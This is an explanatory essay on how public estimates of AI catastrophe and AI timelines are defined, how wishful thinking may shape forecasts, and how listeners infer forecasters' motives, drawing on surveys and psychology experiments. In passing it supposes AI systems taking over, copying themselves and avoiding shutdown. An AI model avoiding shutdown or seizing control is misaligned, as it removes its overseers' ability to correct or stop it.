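# How public AI risk estimates are read as advocacy, and how that changes what forecasters say

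## What a public AI risk estimate is and what listeners can take it to mean

Public AI risk estimates are figures that researchers, company staff and forecasting groups give for how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, or how soon it will reach some level of ability. A typical estimate is "There is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction." For years such figures circulated mostly among people who work on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. In 2026 they reached a mass audience, and many listeners did not take them as estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a post that the chance of human extinction within a decade was over 10%. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that many people took the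 post for either a communications gaffe or fear marketing before the company's stock-market listing.

### Numbers for events with no track record

A 10% estimate of the risk of extinction by AI is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person expects the event. Someone who says 10% finds extinction about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. The estimate can't be calculated like a plane crash rate, by dividing crashes by flights, because extinction by AI has no past cases. The people who give these numbers often admit how rough they are. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer whose own figure is 10% to 20%, telling CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

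A subjective probability can still be good or bad. If a weather forecaster says "10% chance of rain" on a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them, and anyone can check. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way. Suppose one person gives extinction a 10% chance this decade, another gives it 1%, and the decade passes safely. The first person gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the outcome was only 1.1 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first. If extinction does happen, nobody is left to compare the forecasts. A listener deciding whether to believe the 10% can therefore judge only the speaker's arguments and the speaker, and because the arguments are long and technical, many listeners understandably start with the speaker.

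### One sentence, four ways

Take an invented sentence about AI and say it in four ways.

- As a forecast: "There is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction this century."
- As a warning: "Take care, AI could cause human extinction this century."
- As a recommendation: "Governments should halt AI development, because AI could cause human extinction this century."
- As a wish: "I hope that AI causes human extinction this century."

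A forecast is a statement of how likely an event is or when it will happen, and it leaves open whether the event should happen. The warning contains a loose forecast and adds that the event is bad and that the listener ought to pay attention. The recommendation also depends on the claims that a halt would work, that governments could enforce it, and that it would be worth losing the benefits of AI. Someone can accept the 10% estimate and reject all of those claims. The wish doesn't depend on a probability, since people can hope for things they think are impossible.

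AI researchers can be optimistic about AI and still see some risk of catastrophe. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Asked which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, 38% chose a faster pace than the current one, 35% a slower pace and 27% the current pace. These are totals for separate questions, so they don't show how far the most worried respondents were the ones who wanted to slow down. Still, a listener who knew only that a researcher had said "5%" would have had little basis for guessing which pace that researcher preferred.

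### What p(doom) leaves open

The best-known of these estimates is p(doom), informal shorthand for the probability someone assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The exact event varies by speaker, which is one reason some people in the field would rather drop the term.

Some speakers' AI risk estimates cover only the death of every human. Others include an AI takeover, in which AI systems hold power that people cannot win back, though many people may live on. Still others include outcomes in which humanity survives but loses most of what its future could have held, such as a permanent dictatorship that runs on AI. The estimates also cover different periods, which may be ten years, this century or all future time. Some speakers give the overall chance of catastrophe, while others give the chance if someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people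 at nearly everything.

A hypothetical forecaster shows how much this matters. She gives a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2100 and a 30% chance that someone does so within ten years. If it is built, she thinks an AI takeover is 30% likely, and she expects half of all takeovers to end in extinction. She counts every takeover as a ruined future, and adds 10 percentage points for catastrophes this century that ruin the future but leave humans in charge. For simplicity, we assume that any disaster follows soon after superintelligence is built.

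| The event she has in mind | Calculation | Her "p(doom)" |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction within ten years | 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.50 | 4.5% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.50 | 9% |
| AI takeover by 2100 | 0.60 × 0.30 | 18% |
| Loss of most future value by 2100 | 0.18 + 0.10 | 28% |
| AI takeover, if someone builds superintelligence | her starting assumption | 30% |

She can honestly give any of these numbers as her p(doom). A reader who saw the top one in May and the bottom one in June would think she had become much more worried. Her figures also include a guess, not shown in the table, about what people will do to prevent the disaster. Another speaker may mean the chance of disaster if nobody does anything, which will normally be higher.

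Published figures get mixed up in this way. Axios lists Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction next to the 25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave for things going "really, really badly", a different and much vaguer event. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, likens Hubinger's figure to the 10% median from a 2022 survey of AI researchers. The numbers match, but the survey question, which Grace and colleagues reprint, covered "permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction and had no time limit. Hubinger was talking about the death of all humans within ten years, which is a far stronger claim.

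Similar questions can get different answers depending on their wording. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three versions of a question. The median estimate that future AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, with or without a 100-year limit. It was 10% for the version with human inability to control AI as the cause. These answers would make little sense coming from one person, because a catastrophe from loss of control is one kind of catastrophe from AI advances and can't be more likely than AI catastrophe overall. But different people answered each version, and the means (16.2% for AI advances in general, 19.4% for loss of control) are closer than the medians, so part of the gap in medians may come from people favoring round numbers.

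A precise definition of the event makes a risk estimate clearer, but the number still depends heavily on the time window and the assumed conditions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if progress up to 2030 is rapid. The highest of these estimates is 125 times the lowest, although the panel and the event were the same.

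### Timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and that level matters as much as the date. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The 50% date for doing every *occupation* better and more cheaply was 2116. Most readers would struggle to tell the two milestones apart. The form of the question also had a large effect. People asked when the task milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached put it 17 years away, while the answers of people asked for probabilities by fixed years implied 34 years.

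Current timelines are much shorter, and the most careful ones define a milestone and state a condition. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". It defines this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep a team of the world's best humans with no AI.

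That last clause is easy to miss, and the forecasters themselves were vague about it for a while. In August 2026 their group, the AI Futures Project, wrote that it had not been clear whether its dates were for what would actually happen or for how fast AI could go if it moved as fast as technically feasible. Its supplementary materials implied the first, but some of the forecasters had been explicitly assuming the second. The group decided that its dates would assume the fastest feasible pace. A listener who misses this condition will hear "2027" as a plain prediction, while a suspicious listener may take the condition as the whole point of the sentence, a plea for someone to slow things down.

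### Who publishes these numbers

Some people who publish estimates work at AI companies, as Hubinger does. Others are academics, members of forecasting groups such as the AI Futures Project, or campaigners for regulation or a pause. Many fit several of these descriptions.

The AI Futures Project both publishes forecasts and proposes policy. In the summer of 2026 it published timelines, tentative proposals for US regulation of AI and a longer document called *AI 2040: Plan A*, and on September 30 one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, has also combined forecasting with advocacy. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" while announcing that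 he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November he was forecasting a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months and calling for a pause. Company staff campaign too. Nolan mentions a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers asked for tools to slow automated AI development.

Part of the reason is that many of the people who know the systems best work at the companies, so a rule that only outsiders may give estimates would exclude them. The other part is that people's beliefs affect which roles they take. Someone who comes to think that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has a reason to take a safety job, sign a letter or draft a law. Listeners can't tell from outside which came first, so those who see the job or the letter before they hear the estimate may wrongly conclude that it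 led to the estimate.

People who give low estimates can have a stake in AI too. Yann LeCun, who has called AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", founded the AI company AMI Labs, as Axios notes.

### Three conclusions about the speaker

A listener who hears "10%" can draw at least three different conclusions about the person who said it.

Listeners can take an estimate to mean that the speaker wants the outcome. That inference sounds absurd for extinction, but it comes more easily for timelines. Someone who predicts superhuman AI next year can look eager for it.

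Listeners may also conclude that the speaker wants a policy, such as a pause, a licensing law or more money for safety research. Someone who wants such a policy normally dreads the predicted outcome, so a listener who confuses wanting the policy with wanting the outcome gets the speaker's feelings backwards.

Finally, listeners can take an estimate to mean that the speaker benefits from making it. An alarming number can make a company's product look powerful, bring a research group grants, or win an author attention. People who benefit in this way may want neither the catastrophe nor a law to prevent it.

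A listener who reads a forecast as advocacy believes the speaker made it in order to win a policy, attention, money or status. This goes further than noticing that the speaker wants a policy or stands to profit. Members of the AI Futures Project, for example, plainly want regulation, since they publish proposals for it, but the proposals alone don't show whether they picked 2027 to help get it.

Evidence against one of these conclusions may not count against another. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation Hubinger was responding to, wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" in his post, which is quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His resignation is decent evidence that he was not promoting his employer. It doesn't show that he had no wish to change policy, and he did want change, since he urged other researchers in the same post to call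 for different conditions. Sometimes listeners attribute the motive to someone else and consider the speaker merely gullible. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls that when he argued in March 2025 for a significant chance of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board) by 2030, many accused him of buying into the hype of AI chief executives.

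How do listeners infer a motive from a number when the number alone supports none of these conclusions? Most of the relevant experiments used elections, sport or surveillance law, so applying their results to AI requires argument. Once speakers expect listeners to infer a motive, do they publish the same figure, change it, or keep it to themselves?

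## Whether people's wishes shape their forecasts

A listener who treats a forecast as a wish relies on the common belief that people expect what they want. Psychologists call the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it desirability bias. They have looked for it since the 1930s, mainly in elections, sport and games of chance. None of the main experiments asked about AI, so their implications for AI forecasters are debatable.

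### Wishes and expectations go together

Before the US presidential election of 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted a Roosevelt win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted a Hoover win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed many results of this kind and warned against treating them as proof of wishful thinking. Expectations can also shape wishes, as when voters warm to the candidate who seems likely to win. Or someone whose neighbors all praise Hoover may both come to like him and overestimate his support, in which case a common cause shapes the wish and the forecast.

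Following the same people over time helps show which way the influence runs. *Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* reports on uncommitted young voters who gave their preferences and expectations four times in the month before the vote. Their preferences shaped their later expectations, but not the other way round. This is evidence against the bandwagon explanation, at least for these voters, but weaker evidence against a common cause, since what people hear from friends and the news can also change over a month.

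The same problem arises with AI. If the people who want a pause in AI development also give the highest estimates of the risk of catastrophe, wanting a pause may have raised their estimates, or their high estimates may have led them to want one.

### Experiments that hand out the wish

To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to assign people wishes at random and see whether their expectations follow. In a classic design from 1951, people learn what share of a deck's cards carry a picture and say whether they expect to draw one. Drawing a picture wins a point with some decks and loses one with others. When only a tenth of the cards had pictures, almost half of the children in the original study expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. The effect was much smaller in undergraduates, who expected a marked card 61% of the time when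 it won points and 48% when it lost them.

Krizan and Windschitl pooled 12 adult samples from such games, with 841 people in total. The odds that people would predict an outcome were 2.26 times as high when they wanted it as when they didn't. At that ratio, people who predict a card half the time when it would cost them money would predict it about 69% of the time when it would pay.

When experimenters asked for a probability or a level of confidence instead, the average difference across nine samples was 0.01 standard deviations, which is practically zero. Wanting a card made people more likely to predict it, but didn't lead them to rate it as more probable.

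Krizan and Windschitl offer three explanations, which they call speculative, for why wishes affect people's predictions more than their probability estimates. First, someone who knows that half the cards have pictures knows that the probability of drawing one is 50%, so a wish is unlikely to change the estimate. Second, giving a number feels like answering a math question, so people take more care over it. Third, people may need less confidence to predict good news than bad. Someone who thinks a win is 45% likely may still predict a win, while someone who thinks a loss is 55% likely may not predict a loss, although neither has a distorted belief about the odds.

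In these games, the experimenters usually told people the odds, whereas people forecasting an AI catastrophe have to judge the odds themselves. In five experiments on contests such as dart throwing and trivia, where people also had to judge the odds themselves, wishes raised likelihood judgments by 0.20 standard deviations on average. This effect was small and varied a lot between experiments. Dart players rated their own side's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. Trivia players were too optimistic about their teammates in easy categories and too pessimistic in hard ones, perhaps because caring about a teammate made them think mostly about that person and forget that the opponent faced the same questions.

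### Asking what will happen, or what is likely

In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues tested the difference on real contests with no stated odds. In one experiment, 269 students watched about six minutes of a college basketball game. A coin flip assigned each student a team, and the student would get a candy bar if that team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball and trailed by one point. Some students then said which team they thought would win, and the others said which team was *more likely* to win. Logically these are the same question, and both allowed only two answers, yet 75% of the first group picked their own team, compared with 49% of the second.

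Another experiment used still images from an obstacle race in which one runner led throughout and another stayed close behind. Students whose runner won got a pleasant task afterward instead of an unpleasant one. In both contests the difference came almost entirely from people backing the side that was behind.

| Whose supporters | Predicted that their side would win | Judged their side more likely to win |
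|---|---|---|
| Trailing basketball team | 74% | 31% |
| Second-placed runner | 82% | 44% |
| Second-placed runner, repeat with new participants | 66% | 41% |

Supporters of the leading side wanted the outcome that the evidence favored, so they answered both questions in much the same way. Park and colleagues think people tend to answer with a hunch when asked what "will" happen, and turn to the evidence when asked what is "more likely". The 101 people they asked about the two wordings rated "will" as more of a request for a hunch, though the difference was modest (3.34 against 2.88 on a five-point scale).

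Asking about likelihood didn't always remove the bias. In the race, 44% of the second runner's supporters judged him more likely to win, compared with 15% of his rival's supporters.

If the pattern carries over to AI, wishful thinking is more likely to shape the claim "superhuman AI will arrive in 2027" than the estimate "there is a 30% chance that superhuman AI arrives in 2027". But giving a percentage may reduce wishful thinking less for AI than for a ballgame. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people hold back their wishful judgments when they know the outcome can prove them wrong. The outcome can't prove a forecaster wrong for putting the chance of extinction at 1% or 10%.

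### Money and a change of perspective

*Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) tested whether people stop predicting what they wish for when doing so loses them money. In the experiment, 145 Oxford students looked at charts of past wheat prices and predicted the price at a later date. Some were "farmers", who earned more if the price turned out high, and the others were "bakers", who earned more if it turned out low. Both groups also earned a bonus for accuracy. Their predictions couldn't affect the price, so students who wanted the bonus should have ignored their role. A cautious farmer even had a reason to predict too low, so that the bonus would help make up for lower earnings if the price turned out low.

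Farmers nevertheless predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did, a little under 4% of the range from £4,000 to £16,000. This gap excludes 13 students who admitted to misreporting their best guesses; with them included, it was £390. Raising the maximum accuracy bonus from £1 to £5 did not reduce the bias. The bias was more than twice as large on the charts that students felt least sure about as on the others (£635 against £269).

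Mayraz concludes that wishful thinking affects all subjective beliefs and may well survive in high-stakes decisions. An experiment with a top bonus of £5 can't really support that conclusion. The finding about uncertainty seems more useful here. An AI timeline is also a guess at a point on a long scale, with little evidence to constrain it, so a forecaster's wishes could easily affect it.

Asking people to take the other side's perspective doesn't reliably make their wishes influence their forecasts less, either. In an earlier study of the 2016 US election, people's expectations followed their preferences less closely after they imagined the world through the eyes of someone with different voting preferences. Smith, Windschitl and Crawley (2026), in *Wishful thinking in the 2020 U.S. presidential election*, tried a similar exercise the day before the 2020 vote and offered $1 for a correct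 prediction. About 82% of Donald Trump's supporters and 86% of Joe Biden's predicted that their own candidate would win. The exercise had no detectable effect on predictions, though most participants who considered the other side's voters recognized that those voters tended to expect their own candidate to win.

In this election, people's percentage forecasts were correlated with their preferences almost as strongly as their yes-or-no predictions were (0.63 versus 0.69). Researchers can't randomly assign a preference for a president, so some of that link may come from what the two camps read and whom they talk to. Still, these correlations are a reason not to rely too heavily on the clean results from card games.

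### Pulls toward the worst outcome

Desirability bias should make estimates of a disaster's probability too low, because a wishful thinker who dreads human extinction will underestimate how likely it is. At least two other tendencies could push estimates up.

People sometimes brace for bad news by lowering their expectations to soften a possible disappointment. Krizan and Windschitl describe experiments in which students who were short of money rated their chance of receiving an extra university bill higher than better-off students did. Students also thought they were more likely to test positive for an invented enzyme deficiency when they were told it was severe. This pessimism grew as the news got closer, and it appeared only when the bad news was about the students themselves.

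This theory doesn't fit extinction well, because there is no set date on which people would learn the outcome, and no one would survive to feel disappointed. Bracing seems more plausible in someone who expects a crisis within months or worries about losing a job to AI.

Park and colleagues cite several researchers who propose that the other tendency, to overestimate dangers, arises because too much optimism can do more harm than too much pessimism. For example, if a fire alarm goes off in an office and staying in a burning building is 99 times as bad as walking out for nothing, it makes sense to leave whenever the chance of a fire is above 1%. A careful person who puts the chance at 2% leaves and still says "2%". The bias arises if the urge to leave makes a fire seem more likely, so that they sincerely say "20%".

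Underestimating the risk of extinction is far worse than overestimating it, so a researcher who finds even a 1% risk intolerable might drift toward a higher number without noticing. The experiments don't show whether any AI researcher has done so. If some have, their estimates are too high because they badly want to avoid extinction, though some listeners take a high estimate as a sign that the researcher wants it.

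### What divides AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute studied the disagreement over AI risk through an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people with opposing views. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The concerned participants were all experts in the field. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at forecasting world events.

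Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among skeptics. Not all of this small convergence came from persuasion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

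Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years explained little of it. One of the best questions the participants found for narrowing the gap was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

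The two sides differed much more about the long run. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% for the skeptics, 88% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. The two groups gave similar chances to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years (40% for the concerned, 30% for the skeptics).

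These dates reflected different general outlooks. The skeptics distrusted long chains of theoretical argument and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

A difference in values is harder to find. Several skeptics called their own low estimates worrying, and one thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying justified the same policies as a 25% chance. Someone who thinks that way doesn't need a high estimate to support a strong policy. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, likewise describes divisions that persist even though both sides want AI to benefit humanity.

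However, unlike the card experiments, Rosenberg and colleagues' study did not randomly assign which outcome people wanted. The researchers leave open that "non-epistemic factors" such as motivated reasoning played a part. They also found that each group would learn a great deal from news that their peers had changed their minds. They think this is mostly because people trust their peers' reasoning, but it could also reflect a wish to fit in. And because the 22 participants were chosen for their disagreement, the study can't show how AI researchers in general arrive at their estimates.

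The bias found in the laboratory is too small to produce this gap. In the dart games, the largest difference was about ten percentage points. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, which would raise the skeptics' 0.12% to only 0.18%. To reach 20%, a wish would have to multiply the odds by about 200. Wishes about a career or a life's work may be far stronger than wishes about a candy bar, but an effect that large seems unlikely.

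### Who ends up giving the estimates

A field can produce high estimates without any wishful thinking if people who are worried about catastrophe are more likely to join it. For example, if 900 of 1,000 computer scientists put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and the other 100 put it at 20%, their average estimate is 2.9%. If half of the worried group then go into AI safety but only 2% of the others do, the new field has 50 worried members and 18 unworried ones. Its average estimate is about 15%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

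The numbers are invented, but the process resembles real cases. In *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, recommends an interview about the forecasting research alongside a guide to preventing an AI-related catastrophe. Readers who find the danger convincing are presumably the most likely to change careers. The collaboration recruited its concerned group through referrals from the effective altruism community, a movement that encourages people to work where they can do the most good, and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

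Selection also shapes the groups that consider the risk low. People who think the risk is tiny have fewer qualms about building AI products. Superforecasters earn that title on questions that resolve within a few years, where predicting little change is often right, so people with the skeptics' outlook may be more likely to become superforecasters.

Everyone's estimate contains some error, and people who overestimate a danger are more likely to join a field devoted to it. The field's average estimate may therefore be too high even if every member is sincere, which gives listeners a fair reason to adjust it downward. But that adjustment depends on how the group formed, and it would be the same if the members had no wishes about the outcome.

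### How far the suspicion is justified

Readers have most reason to suspect wishful thinking when a forecaster predicts something without qualification, would welcome the outcome and has little evidence. One example is a founder who hopes for superhuman AI and declares that it will arrive next year. They have less reason to suspect it of a safety researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance, since hardly anyone wants extinction.

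But the researcher may also wish to have been right. Someone who has spent ten years on the dangers of AI would lose standing, and perhaps a sense of purpose, if the dangers turned out to be slight. That person can want the risk to be real while dreading the catastrophe. Krizan and Windschitl find the evidence for motivated reasoning in general, such as going easy on arguments for a welcome conclusion, more compelling than the evidence for desirability bias in forecasts. An executive whose fortune depends on the risk being small is likewise drawn to arguments that it is small.

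It is reasonable to look harder at the arguments of people with a stake, whichever way their estimates point, but much less reasonable to infer their wishes from their estimates. Someone who says "10%" may be a wishful thinker who would otherwise have said 15%, an anxious one who would otherwise have said 5%, or someone with no bias.

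## How listeners infer a forecaster's wishes from a forecast

A forecast is weak evidence of what the forecaster wants, but many listeners treat it as a good clue. A listener who concludes from a forecast that the forecaster wants the predicted outcome is making a preference inference. Stavrova (2019), in *Social Perception of Forecasters*, ran three experiments with invented forecasters to test how readily people make this inference. The experiments were not about AI.

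### A legal expert and a referendum

The first experiment involved 296 psychology students in the Netherlands, a few months before the country's March 2018 referendum on a law that would let the security services monitor people's online behavior more closely. The students read about Paul van den Bos, a legal expert and political forecaster. Half of them learned that Paul expected most voters to reject the law, so that it wouldn't take effect, and the other half that he expected it to survive the vote and take effect. All of them then guessed whether Paul supported the law, whether he wanted it to take effect and how he would vote.

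Students rated Paul's support for the law on a combined scale from 1 (against it) to 9 (for it). Their ratings averaged 5.76 if he had predicted that the law would take effect and 3.64 if he had predicted that it wouldn't. This gap of 1.30 standard deviations is very large for a psychology experiment. If you picked one student at random from each group, the one who had read that Paul expected the law to take effect would rate him as more supportive about four times out of five.

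The forecast also affected students' view of Paul's general politics. People on the right tend to support surveillance powers more than people on the left do, and students placed Paul further to the right when he expected the law to take effect (5.39 against 4.57 on a nine-point scale). The forecast had no detectable effect on the students' own views of the law.

Paul's job was to predict a vote, which he could do from opinion polls without caring about the result. But the students had to give some answer, and they knew almost nothing else about him. An average of 5.76 is also not far above the midpoint of 5, so they didn't see him as a strong supporter. Because no group read about Paul without a forecast, we can't tell whether predicting success made him look like a supporter, predicting failure made him look like an opponent, or both.

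### Twenty-eight predictions

People who talk about a surveillance law usually have an opinion on it, so Stavrova's second experiment covered a much wider range of events. She recruited 198 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks. They read one-line predictions by 28 people, such as "Jessica thinks that it will rain tomorrow" or "James thinks that scientists will find a cure for cancer soon". Half of the participants read that each person thought the event would happen, and half read that each person didn't think it would. All participants then rated how much each person wanted the event to happen, from 1 to 9.

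On average, people who predicted an event seemed to listeners to want it more than people who didn't (4.92 against 3.99, a gap of 0.52 standard deviations). The gap varied widely by event, from −0.24 to 1.36 standard deviations. In the negative case, the person who predicted the event seemed to want it slightly less, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Participants also rated how likely and how desirable they themselves found each event. The correlation between the two ratings (0 means unrelated, 1 a perfect match) averaged 0.29 and ranged from −0.17 to 0.72. Participants inferred a forecaster's preferences most strongly for the events where their own wishes and forecasts were most closely linked. Across the 28 events, the inferred and actual links had a correlation of 0.80. Listeners therefore seem to have a good sense of which topics people are wishful about.

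Listeners did worse when the participants who most wanted an event thought it least likely, as with an end to international terrorism and a rise in income inequality. Listeners who knew this would have guessed that a person predicting either event wanted it less. They did not clearly make that guess for any of the 28 events.

How widely people agree on whether an event is desirable also mattered. Stavrova distinguishes events that nearly everyone wants or nearly everyone dreads from mixed-desirability outcomes, which some people want and others don't. Participants readily inferred wishes from forecasts about elections, sporting contests, new products and the weather, but not from forecasts about income inequality or the end of terrorism. Stavrova attributes this to how much listeners already know about the forecaster's wishes. A stranger's prediction that a certain party will win is a useful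 hint about which party they favor, but you already know they would want a cure for cancer before they predict one.

The limit has exceptions. In her summary of the research for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Stavrova lists falling crime among the predictions that people took as a sign of support, although hardly anyone is against falling crime. The limit also sets in sooner for undesirable events. By the coefficients Stavrova reports, the inference disappears when an event is about 2.5 points less desirable than average on the nine-point scale, or nearly 5 points more desirable. These estimates are rough at the extremes because there were only 28 events, but they suggest that people are especially reluctant to think that someone wants a thing everybody dreads.

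A more mundane possible explanation is that the rating scale didn't go low enough. If everyone gives a forecaster the lowest possible score for wanting a disaster, the scores can't show whether the forecast made a difference. The pattern held when Stavrova repeated the analysis with a method designed for this problem, and again when the analysis allowed for how much the ratings of each event varied.

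### A supporter who expects to lose

Listeners often know what a forecaster wants because the forecaster has told them. In the third experiment, 192 people read about Jack, who supported a political party in a small European country and approved of its program. Half read that Jack thought his party's chances in the next election were very good, and the other half read that he thought they were very slim.

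| What participants thought of Jack (scale of 1 to 9) | He expected victory | He expected defeat |
|---|---|---|
| How much he wanted his party to win | 7.99 | 7.16 |
| How strongly he identified with it | 7.87 | 7.31 |
| How likely he was to vote for it | 8.59 | 7.84 |
| How likely he was to vote at all | 8.38 | 7.59 |

Some of these doubts make sense, since a person who thinks an election is lost may well stay home. It is harder to see why he would want victory less. But participants' doubts were mild, and they still saw the pessimistic Jack as a committed supporter, so the experiment doesn't show that listeners ignore what forecasters say they want.

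Listeners who doubt a fan's loyalty because he predicts his team will lose may be partly right. *Betting Your Favorite to Win* (2016) examined whether people would bet against their preferred presidential candidate or sports team to soften the blow of a loss. It reports that many were reluctant because such a bet would have made them feel disloyal. If loyal fans avoid these bets, a fan who makes one is somewhat more likely to be lukewarm. But saying "we'll probably lose" is easier than betting on it, and loyal supporters say it all the time.

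The SPSP summary mentions several reasons people might predict an outcome they don't want: fear of jinxing the result they prefer, a wish to be accurate, and hope that a warning will get others to prevent the outcome. Its example is Doug Sosnik, a Democrat who predicted in the *Washington Post* in 2017 that Donald Trump would win reelection in 2020. Readers who took this prediction as a sign of sympathy for Trump would have been wrong.

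The nearest equivalent in AI may be an employee of an AI company who thinks progress will be slow. Her colleagues know she wants the company to succeed, but if they react as Stavrova's participants did, they will think she is a little less committed than a colleague who expects a breakthrough next year. This inference rests on analogy, and it would be easy to test.

### What people assume about other people's beliefs

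Stavrova suggests two reasons why people infer a forecaster's wishes from a forecast. One is that their own forecasts often follow their wishes, so they expect the same of others. The other is that people tend to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. Both explanations require listeners to assume that wishes influence beliefs.

*So Good It Has to Be True* (Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman, 2017) tested that assumption. Forty people watched a stick figure called Josh play a game in which a marble bounces off rows of pegs and lands in one of two bins. An arrow showed where the marble would drop, so anyone could judge roughly which bin was more likely. The participants estimated what *Josh* thought the chances were. In some rounds nothing was at stake, and in others a spinning wheel decided whether Josh would win or lose a dollar if the marble landed in a certain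 bin. The bet was left to the wheel because an observer who saw Josh choose it could have reasoned that he bet on a bin because he thought it likely, which involves no wishful thinking.

Observers expected Josh to overestimate his chance of winning a dollar and underestimate his chance of losing one, compared with rounds in which nothing was at stake. When another forty people played the game for real dollars, their estimates did not change with the stakes.

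The effect is probably not a fluke, because Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman had already found it in their 2015 conference paper, *So good it has to be true*. In that study, 100 observers thought that Josh would rate a winning outcome about 6 percentage points more likely, and a losing one about 5 points less likely, than the same outcome with no money attached. It made no difference whether he stood to gain $5 or $50. Observers seem to have applied a simple rule that people's estimates lean toward what they want, without considering how much Josh wanted it.

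Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman don't know why observers got the players wrong. Perhaps people think everyone is prone to wishful thinking but only they are clever enough to correct for it. Or they may think a dollar means more to others than to themselves.

People are sometimes right to infer a forecaster's wishes from a forecast. Wishes and expectations do go together when people forecast elections, and Stavrova's participants had a good idea of where that link is strong. The observers' error was to expect the link in a setting where it was absent. The board made the odds fairly clear, and the card experiments showed that wishes have little effect on probability estimates in games with known odds. Stavrova's participants made a similar error with terrorism and inequality.

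### Why forecasts against the speaker's wishes persuade more

If listeners assume that people's wishes bias their beliefs, they should correct for that bias when they learn from others. For example, they should give little weight to a baseball fan's prediction that his team will win, but more to the same prediction from a fan of a rival team.

Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman turned this idea into a mathematical model. Suppose that a fan is judging how good a team is. Let *b* be a possible level of skill, *e* the match results the fan has seen, and *d* what the fan wants. An observer who thinks that fans are objective assumes that they follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence:

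p(b | e) ∝ p(e | b) × p(b)

In words, the fan's belief in a level of skill after seeing the results is proportional to how probable those results would be at that level, multiplied by how plausible the fan found that level beforehand. An observer who thinks that fans are wishful changes one term:

p(b | e, d) ∝ p(e | b) × p(b | d)

The fan's starting belief now depends on what he wants, so he starts out too hopeful. He still reads the results correctly and changes his mind when they are bad enough.

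In an invented example, three people watch a team play ten matches. The team's fan starts as if he had already seen it win seven matches out of ten, a neutral spectator five, and a rival team's fan three. Each predicts a win if the team has won at least half of all twenty matches, real and imagined. The team's fan therefore predicts a win after three real victories, the neutral spectator after five, and the rival's fan after seven.

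A listener who hears "they'll win" can reason backward from the forecast to what prompted it. Suppose she knows nothing about the team, so any number of wins from zero to ten seems equally likely to her.
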